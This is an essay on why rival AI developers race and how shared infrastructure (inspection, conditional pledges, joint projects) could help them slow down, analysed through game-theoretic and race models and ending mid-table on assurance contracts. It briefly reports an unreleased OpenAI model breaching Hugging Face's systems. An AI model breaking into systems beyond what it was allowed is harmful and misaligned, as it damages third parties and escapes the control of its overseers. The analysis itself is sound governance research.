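# Coordination Problems in Developing High-Impact Technologies and Proposals for Shared Infrastructure

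## The coordination problem and what rivals could share

A coordination problem arises when parties who choose separately end up worse off than if they had chosen together. Developers of a powerful and dangerous technology may all prefer a slower pace that leaves time for safety work, yet each may hurry because it expects the others to. Nuclear power and biotechnology have had versions of this problem. The most prominent case today is advanced artificial intelligence, where a few frontier developers (the companies or state projects that build the most capable systems of their time) compete for the lead.

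In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, using AI systems to build the next ones, and that capabilities could then outgrow anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for mechanisms developers could use in future, not for a slowdown now.

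One of them was Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei can slow Anthropic's work, but he has no authority over OpenAI, Google or the Chinese laboratories, and no easy way to prove to them that Anthropic has slowed. The missing tools concern these two problems. Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible, while pacing means deliberately slowing their growth, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

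### Externalities, public goods and club goods

An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than those who made the decision that caused it, such as factory smoke that reaches people who never bought the factory's products. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expected AI to produce externalities that the law would struggle to make the responsible company pay for. A failure in a critical system could injure people who never dealt with the developer, the damage could exceed what the company or its insurer can pay, and future generations cannot penalise a company for harm it does to them. A company that pays for only part of the damage from an accident will tend to spend too little on preventing accidents.

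Delay also harms third parties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down while predicting that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a slower pace postponed a cure, patients would bear most of the harm.

A high-impact technology, as used here, offers a large prize to the leader and can harm everyone, including the leader. In nuclear power, a reactor's owner keeps the income from its electricity, but an accident turns the public against every reactor, as American operators found after Three Mile Island in 1979. In biology, two laboratories made forms of bird flu in 2011 that spread through the air between ferrets. The laboratories got the scientific credit, while everyone bore the risk of an escape. In AI, the prize is unusually large. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of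 the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. It is less certain that the prize goes to whoever arrives first. Askell and colleagues noted that latecomers often do better in other industries, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If the first-mover advantage in AI is weak, developers have less reason to race.

Rivals can also produce benefits for one another. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. National defence is the textbook case. A club good is also not depleted by use, but its owners can restrict it to members, as a cinema restricts its films to ticket holders. A published method for detecting deception in AI models is a public good, whereas a database of safety incidents that only contributing companies can read is a club good. A government computing centre for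 safety researchers is neither, despite being "public" in the everyday sense, because chip time used by one team is unavailable to the others.

Public goods encourage free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob and Sally, who each value a radio station at 100, when the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both stay at zero. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays for a station worth 200 to them together. Two AI developers would have the same incentives with an expensive safety method that either could copy once the other had paid for it.

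### Two games between two developers

Take two developers, A and B, each of which must either race or pace. Higher numbers stand for outcomes that a developer likes better, and A's number comes first in each pair. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs look like this:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 4 rather than 3 by racing if B paces, and 1 rather than 0 if B races, so A races either way. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both paced. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The study of this game has since become a field of its own.

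Trust does not solve this problem for A and B. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will pace. A's expected payoff is 3p from pacing and 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 from racing. Racing is therefore worth one point more whatever the value of p, even if A is certain that B will pace. Pacing becomes the better choice only if the payoffs change. A two-point penalty on racing would be enough, because racing alone would then yield 2 and joint racing −1, making pacing better whatever the other developer did. But someone would have to detect racing and have the power to enforce the penalty.

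The assurance game has the same two choices and a different order of preference:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A now gets 4 by pacing and only 3 by racing, so A paces. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing, so A races. Each developer's best reply is to do what the other does. Joint pacing and joint racing are both equilibria, outcomes in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice, but both sides prefer joint pacing. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

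A lacks confidence that its rival will pace. If p is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4p to A on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so pacing is the better choice once p passes two-thirds. Below that, A races although it would rather not. A developer that has no information about its rival, and so assumes even odds, expects 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing. Game theorists call the racing outcome "risk-dominant" here, and this is why a shared preference for pacing may not be enough. The confidence also has to be well founded, because a developer that paces on a false assurance gets 0, the worst payoff in the game.

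Askell and colleagues named five things that make cooperation more likely: greater trust, a higher payoff from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a lower payoff from mutual defection. In the assurance game, a one-point change in the helpful direction to any one of the four payoffs lowers the confidence that A needs from two-thirds to one-half. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the wider the gap in payoff between joint restraint and a joint race, the less confidence each state needs to cooperate with a treaty on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Verification, in which outsiders check that a party is doing what it promised, can therefore be far from perfect and still work.

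The order of moves also matters. If A can pace first and let B see it, B's best reply in the assurance game is to pace too, which solves the coordination problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would defect to get the payoff of 4, so A, expecting this, would not pace first.

Adding developers makes assurance harder. Suppose there are five developers with the same payoffs, and a single racer spoils the result for all who pace. If each developer is 90% sure that each of the others will pace, and treats their choices as independent, the chance that all four others pace is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just short of the two-thirds needed, so everyone races.

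### Which game the developers are in

Axios described AI companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and people who favour racing usually assume that states face the same dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out their view as a matrix in which racing is the dominant choice, then disputes it. Katzke and Futerman also reject this view, arguing that a race for superintelligence risks war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power in the winning country. Given these risks, they argue, a state confident that its rival would hold back would prefer to hold back too.

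The disagreement is about whether racing alone is worth more than pacing together. Racing becomes more attractive as the leader's prize grows, and less attractive if the resulting harm would also strike the leader. Formal models support this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that as the harm from losing control rises, states go from being forced to race to facing a problem of trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that for two profit-seeking firms, racing is the only possible outcome when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and either can happen in between.

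Nobody has measured these payoffs, and rivals may disagree about them. Suppose A has the preferences of the assurance game and would hold back if B did, while B has those of the prisoner's dilemma because it thinks the prize is worth the danger. B races whatever A does, and A, knowing this, races too. Confidence alone may therefore not prevent a race. Repeated dealings can soften the dilemma, since a developer that cheats can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues observe that this brings it closer to a stag hunt, but caution that very rapid progress in AI would make the contest more like a single round, with little time for retaliation.

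### What shared infrastructure could change

Shared infrastructure means the facilities, institutions, rules or tools that rival developers use or pay for in common. It includes jointly funded inspectorates as well as shared computing facilities. The proposals are easiest to compare by what they would change in the two games.

| What changes | Effect on the developers' choice | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
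| Payoffs | Joint pacing brings more, or lone racing brings less | Conditional pledges; agreements to share the gains |
| Knowledge of what rivals do | Each side can be more confident that the other is pacing | Shared inspectors, audits and incident reports; checks between countries |
| Power to enforce | A promise to pace becomes binding | Speed limits with legal force; legal permission for competitors to cooperate |
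| Speed of safety work | Each period of pacing achieves more | Shared safety research; public computing; common defences |
| Number of separate developers | Fewer independent decisions can start a race | A joint project |

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, instead sorted possible institutions by function, from safety research to the control of inputs such as compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. They judged that monitoring compliance and controlling inputs would help manage geopolitical rivalry, but that setting safety standards would not. The two games suggest this is because a written standard alone changes neither what a racer gains nor what its rivals can see.

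An assurance contract, one of the proposals that change payoffs, is a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too. A developer that signs therefore does not risk pacing alone and getting a payoff of 0. A credible contract could be sufficient in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each signatory would still gain by breaking the pledge once it took effect, so the contract would also need a penalty for doing so.

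The first step of Amodei's plan is to place embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like an employee's, inside each frontier developer, because other developers cannot rely on a commitment that no outsider can check. The nuclear industry has an older arrangement of this type. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (OpenAI, 2019) recounts that after Three Mile Island, American operators created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. The shared results are a club good. Askell and colleagues suggest that the institute has outperformed a comparable scheme in the chemicals industry because a government regulator with real sanctions backs it. If so, the case is weak evidence for inspection without enforcement. Current proposals also combine the two. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier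 Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles for legislation from Amodei's later essay, including both embedded evaluators and a speed limit.

Enforcement is also difficult because a cartel, too, solves a prisoner's dilemma. Companies in a price war would all earn more if they stopped, but customers benefit from the lower prices, so competition law bars the companies from agreeing to stop. An agreement among AI companies to develop more slowly may protect the public from a shared danger or protect the companies from competition, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

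Shared safety work can be a public good, open to everyone, or a club good, restricted to those who fund it. In the radio station example, if Bob and Sally could shut out anyone who had not paid, Sally would no longer gain 100 by leaving the bill to Bob. She would get nothing, compared with 25 if she paid her half, so the dilemma would become an assurance game. Restricting a safety method to the companies that helped fund it would create the same incentive. But it would also leave the excluded developers with less safe systems, whose accidents could harm members and everyone else. Exclusion therefore does the most harm for technologies with the widest externalities.

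In a joint project, several parties own or govern one organisation that develops the technology in place of separate rivals. Its members would no longer face a choice between racing and pacing among themselves, because they would decide the speed of development within the organisation. The project and any capable developer outside it would still face that choice in dealing with each other.

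## Why developers race when all would prefer to slow down

Formal models of technology races derive the payoffs from what developers can choose, what they want and what they know about one another, whereas the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game take the payoffs as given. Researchers can therefore use these models to study which changes would make a race less dangerous and how large those changes would have to be.

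### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

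A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, that point seldom changes the winner, but if μ is 0.5, it can put the weakest team ahead of the strongest.

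In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Each victory it takes from a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has raised the chance of a disaster by ε. It stops cutting precautions when gain and loss balance, which happens when s × e/μ equals 1/n. The safety level is therefore

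s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. Below that ceiling, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the level of safety.

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, each team settles on a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. If all five took full precautions, each would still win one race in five, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.08 to 0.2. But any one team would then gain by taking slightly fewer precautions, which would give the others reason to do the same.

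If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams stay fairly careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. The runner-up can win only by accepting a safety level Δ below the leader's. The leader cuts its own precautions just far enough to make that unattractive, to a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1 and Δ is 0.3, the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

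For μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams raises the risk except where the risk is already zero, and teams are always safest when none knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be safer when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and μ (the importance of capability) at 0.5, the risk is 67% instead of 78%. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a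 great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

These percentages depend on convenient assumptions, such as the even spread of capabilities, and are not a forecast for AI. The direction of the effects is more useful. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects would help, and that researchers should favour technical approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. But in their model some team always finishes the race, and no team can slow down partway to see whether its rivals do the same, an option central to the present debate.

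### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, models two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest possible) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses, and the capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently cope with. It can be above or below the frontier, and it rises at a constant speed g of less than 1.

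There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a rate λ, called the hazard, and permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm is ahead. With a hazard of 0.9, the chance of getting through one unit of time without a disaster is 41%. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up with them.

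Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A facing a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0.

Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, equal progress raises both firms' profits. The firms discount future profits at rate r. In this model, pacing means advancing at speed g along the safety threshold.

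Suppose both firms slow from full speed to g. Each loses some growth from its own slower progress but regains part of it because its rival is slower too, so the net loss of growth is (1 − g)(α − β). Now suppose a firm with a small lead slows while its rival keeps racing. It regains nothing and loses (1 − g)α. Either way the firm escapes the hazard λ for as long as the frontier stays on the threshold. Comparing λ with these two costs gives the model's cutoffs:

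| Hazard above the threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Less than (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium; permanent pacing is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| More than (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium; racing everywhere is not |

These results apply when the hazard is constant and firms base their decisions only on the current state of the race. If the hazard instead grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

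When α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a constant hazard of 0.9 lies between them. If both firms pace from the threshold, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and they discount them at 3. Pacing is then worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each firm, measured in multiples of the profit from one unit of time at the starting rate. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but subtracting the hazard reduces the value to 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345. Both firms would therefore prefer that both pace. Racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that slows alone lowers its growth rate by 1 and its hazard by only 0.9.

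The loss from trying restraint can be small. In a version of the model where the danger grows with distance and the effective hazard is again 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that paces until its rival catches up, hoping the rival will then pace too. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. But a firm that is sure its rival will race has no reason to accept even this small loss.

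The middle region is another form of the assurance game. Below the lower cutoff, the firms have no coordination problem. Each earns more when both race than when both pace, so neither wants the restraint that a pledge or an inspector would help them achieve, though the public may want it badly. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses. A developer that cares about profit and thinks the risk is low would need a penalty or a legal duty to make it slow down.

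Unexpectedly, stronger competition for customers can help firms sustain pacing at smaller risks. If a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit more (a higher β), joint racing is less profitable and the lower cutoff falls. In the example, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a stronger dislike of a rival's success instead raises the risk of disaster. The results differ because a single winner takes the prize in that model, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms both keep earning and both suffer from a long contest.

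Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8. The hazard of 0.9 is then above both, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. This result requires the hazard to appear at full strength as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold. If the danger instead builds gradually from zero, a race remains possible even when safety progress is close to the firms' top speed.

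An agreement can also come too late. Two firms that have raced past the threshold side by side must pause before they can pace, and during the pause they gain no new capability while the danger continues. In the example, pausing is worthwhile only if the frontier is less than about 0.06 above the threshold, a distance that racing firms cover in roughly 0.12 units of time. After that, both prefer to keep racing, even though they would have accepted the same agreement at the threshold.

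### How long a firm can hide its progress

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. In practice, a developer's most capable model is often unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between building a model internally and deploying it. The model earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

A firm that has agreed to pace can now race in secret for L units of time. Once its rival notices, both race for good, but the cheater keeps the lead it has built up. With the numbers above, cheating is worth

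B(L) = (1 − exp(−2.4L))/2.4 + exp(−2.4L)/2.9.

The first term is what the cheater earns while its rival is still moving at half speed. During that period, the cheater's profit grows at a rate of 1.5, because its own full speed adds 2 and its rival's half speed subtracts 0.5. The 2.4 is the discount rate of 3 plus the hazard of 0.9, minus this growth rate. The second term is the value of the race that follows, including the advantage from the cheater's lead.

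Pacing lasts as long as cheating is worth no more than honest pacing, which is worth 0.4. Setting B(L) = 0.4 gives exp(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L is about 0.61. The unit of time is arbitrary, so this does not translate directly into months. In that time, a firm developing at full speed would multiply its profit by about 3.4 if its rival stood still.

If cheating is detected immediately, the cheater gets 0.345, the same as from racing. Its payoff rises to 0.382 with a detection lag of 0.3, to 0.410 with a lag of 1, and to 0.417 if it is never caught. With a lag of 1, the deceived firm gets only 0.258. Each firm then likes cheating best, followed by joint pacing, joint racing and being deceived, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Without secrecy, a firm that was confident its rival would slow down would do so too, but secrecy alone is enough to make cheating the better choice even then.

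The tolerable lag also depends heavily on how dangerous the firms believe the technology to be. It shrinks from 0.61 to about 0.09 when the hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sustain pacing at any lag above the upper hazard cutoff, while no amount of openness makes pacing possible below the lower one. Inspection is therefore most useful between the cutoffs, and has to be fastest where developers are only moderately worried. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators as one way to shorten the lag. However, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

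### Why knowing more about rivals can help or harm

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals raises the risk, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps firms hold back. Firms learn about capability in both models, but the models differ in what a firm can do with that knowledge.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their precautions once. A leader that learns of a close rival has a reason to drop precautions, and nobody can respond later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other. A firm that speeds up knows that its rival will see this and speed up too, which removes most of the gain. An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines firms that decide when to stop for good. Fast detection similarly limits how far the frontier can go, because if one firm stops and the other learns of it quickly, the firm still racing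 gains little extra lead and has little reason to continue.

Openness is therefore risky if developers can see how close their rivals are but have no time, or no arrangement, to respond. This could happen near the end of a very fast race. The risk suggests that an inspector should confirm that each developer is keeping to an agreed limit, but be more careful about publishing exactly how far each one has got. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged, however, that secrecy about capabilities can damage the trust developers need to reach an agreement.

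### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, while Armstrong and colleagues allow any number but fix it at the start. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, models many developers, with newcomers arriving at random and audits that catch 80% of the cheaters they examine. Young concludes that cooperation can last if the benefits of shared knowledge outweigh the gains from secrecy, verification is cheap enough, and punishment is severe enough. But the proof is a sketch, and it relies on a theorem for games in which everyone observes everything, which isn't true in Young's model because the audits miss some cheaters. It is still unclear how well pacing survives when new competitors keep arriving.

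None of these models accounts separately for open-weight AI systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When a developer publishes such a system, developers who are behind get much of its capability without having to build it, and no later agreement can recall the copies. Frontier developers who slow down would then gain less time than the models imply.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China, but they model players that maximise profit. A government might accept heavy economic losses to avoid falling behind a military rival, which is closer to the race Armstrong and colleagues model when enmity between competitors is high.

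The model also assumes that the safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, g, whatever the firms do or spend. In reality, researchers often need capable AI systems to study how such systems fail, and can use them to carry out the research. A pause could therefore slow safety work and lengthen the wait for the threshold to catch up. Stronger systems could equally speed up safety research if developers chose to use them for it. The argument about pacing depends a good deal on which effect is larger, and a model with a fixed g cannot settle that.

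Finally, capability grows no faster than a constant top speed, so a firm that races in secret until the limit of 0.61 gains a lead of only about 0.3 in the example. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a firm could use a hidden lead to widen that lead further, and the longest lag at which pacing could still work would probably be much shorter.

### When every developer means well

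All the models so far depend on rivals wanting different things. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how things can go wrong even when everyone involved wants only the common good.

Suppose that five developers could each release a powerful model, that the release would in fact do more harm than good, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. One release is enough. The chance that nobody makes the mistake is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that someone releases the model. In general, with N developers who each have a probability p of error, the chance is

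1 − (1 − p)^N.

The most optimistic developer decides for everyone whether to proceed, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that the most optimistic one is badly wrong. This can happen even if no developer is greedy or reckless, so trusting one another's motives does not prevent it.

The 41% figure assumes that the five developers err independently. Real developers run similar tests and read the same research, so their mistakes will tend to coincide. If they always erred together, the chance of release would be only 10%, the same as with a single developer. The curse is therefore strongest when developers rely on private evidence that they do not compare.

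The unilateralist's curse can also work against restraint. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic applies when any member of a group can spoil a plan that needs everyone. If a pause required all five developers, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the pause would fail about 41% of the time.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes three kinds of remedy. First, developers can pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although some information is too dangerous to share and people may still disagree afterwards. Second, each developer can allow for the curse by asking how good the release would look if everybody else had decided against it. In the paper's numerical example, where both the true value of an action and the errors in judging it vary by about one unit, a developer acting alone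 should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two developers and to 1 with four. Third, developers can agree to follow a joint decision, such as a majority vote, even if they still think it mistaken. A large group of biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend experiments that recombined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

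An obvious objection to deferring to the majority is that much progress has come from people who ignored it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought this wrong. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, but accept that a strong existing bias towards conformity would weaken the case for encouraging more of it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that people invoke the curse mainly when they want to stop somebody else. For AI, the objection is stronger against a ban on unilateral criticism or whistleblowing than against joint decisions on releasing dangerous systems, since a released system may be impossible to withdraw.

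### The five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues derived their five conditions from a general version of the expected-payoff comparison already made for the two basic games. Let a be a developer's payoff if both cooperate, b its payoff if it cooperates alone, c its payoff if it defects alone, and d its payoff if both defect. With p again the probability that the other cooperates, it will cooperate when

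p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

This inequality has five quantities, and each condition is a helpful change in one of them. The race models give an idea of what could cause these changes.

| Condition | Change | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | p rises | Evidence of how rivals are behaving |
| Shared Upside | a rises | Faster safety progress, which makes pacing more profitable |
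| Low Exposure | b rises | Less enmity, so that losing to a rival matters less |
| Low Advantage | c falls | Shorter concealment; technology in which cutting corners gains little |
| Shared Downside | d falls | A greater danger to the racers themselves, or a penalty on racing |

When the leading developers are close together, a small breach of an agreement to slow down can change who is ahead, so each developer is more tempted to defect and trusts the others less. Disagreement about the danger also reduces trust, because a cautious developer cannot count on restraint from a rival that thinks the risk is small.

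Askell and colleagues note that when one developer visibly trusts another, the other has a reason to trust it in return, and that a visible loss of trust has the opposite effect. A misunderstanding could therefore start a race that nobody intended, so it helps if developers are somewhat willing to forgive an apparent breach. They also acknowledge that cooperation in practice comes in degrees. A company may invest too little in safety without realising it, and if an agreement is vague, its partners may not be able to tell whether the company has broken it.

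### What developers' own rules and conduct suggest

The companies' safety policies show how they expect to behave if a rival does not hold back. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but the existing version still governed its decisions on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical"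 level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic made a larger change. The first version of its policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor quoted an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

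Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force from July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has adopted commitments aimed at meeting the recommendations if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are meeting them too.

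These clauses fit the assurance game well. OpenAI's lets it relax its rules if a rival races, and Anthropic's commitments would require more of it if rivals showed restraint. But the wording is weak evidence of what either company wants. A company with the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma could make the same conditional promise without giving anything up if it expected the condition never to be met. It could also use a rival's conduct as an excuse for weakening rules that had become burdensome. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others press on, had not yet arisen, so it changed its policy in response to a forecast.

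A further danger is that, if several companies have such clauses, each could relax its rules in response to another, even though none wanted to move first. Armstrong and colleagues imagined this process, with teams cutting their precautions a little at a time in response to one another. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would slow the process, provided that outsiders could check whether the company was keeping it.

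Developers' behavior in 2026 was less one-sided than a simple race would predict. By August, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI believed that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training intended for deployment, kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and suspended many research tasks until they met a tougher security standard. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

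OpenAI paused for two weeks without a binding agreement that its rivals would do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the danger to the firm itself may have been high enough to make a pause worthwhile whatever its competitors did. Or two weeks may have been too short to affect its position. The episode shows that a frontier developer will slow down after a serious incident of its own. Pausing for months to prevent harm mostly to other people would be a much harder test.

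### The case that safety already pays

Sceptics of the idea of a race can describe OpenAI's reaction as ordinary commercial prudence. Companies in most industries compete hard without abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues, who think a race to the bottom is a real danger in AI, explain why. Customers pay less for products they believe to be unsafe. A scandal damages a company's reputation, injured people sue, and regulators may respond with burdensome rules. Executives, investors and employees also care about the effects of their company's products, so a model that assumes they seek only profit will tend to exaggerate the problem.

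A fierce race to develop AI may become less dangerous over time. If AI development has no endpoint, companies compete to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that such races tend to produce one dominant company, and that a company with a comfortable lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Its dominance would reduce the pressure to race but concentrate control over the technology.

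The pharmaceutical industry is the sceptics' best example. Drug companies benefit greatly from being first to market, yet they generally do not compete by skipping safety work. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum safety standard a company must meet to compete. If so, the industry supports the view that developers can compete safely, but only under rules that make carelessness expensive for all of them.

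AI has weaker versions of these protections. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and companies may be overconfident because they do not fully understand how their models reach decisions. The expertise regulators need is scarce, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. Courts and customers mostly react after harm occurs, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic. Very rapid progress would make this delay worse. A system far ahead of its rivals could also be so valuable that its owner would hardly care about losing customers.

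The Hugging Face breach partly supports both sides. OpenAI tightened its practices quickly, as the sceptics would expect. But the model responsible was unreleased, so no customer had been able to examine it or refuse to buy it, and the pressure came only after the model had broken into another company's systems. Commercial incentives can make a developer correct a failure once it is public, if the developer survives it. They do much less to prevent the first failure, and this weakness matters more as the worst possible failure becomes more severe.

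## Conditional pledges and sharing the gains

An assurance contract removes the risk of slowing down alone, while an agreement to share the prize makes it less costly to finish second.

### How an assurance contract works

The parties first write down what each must do, for how long, and what counts as a breach. AI developers might agree, for example, to cap the computing power each uses for training over the next year. They then set a threshold, the number of signatures the contract needs to take effect. Developers sign before a deadline, and someone they all trust counts the signatures. If the count falls short, the contract lapses. If it reaches the threshold, the terms bind every signatory, and an enforcer has to watch for breaches and punish them.

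Suppose there are four labs. Each lab that paces gives every lab, itself included, a benefit of 2 from lower risk, and pays 5 in lost business. A lab's payoff depends on how many of the other three pace:

| Other labs that pace | Payoff if this lab races | Payoff if this lab paces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
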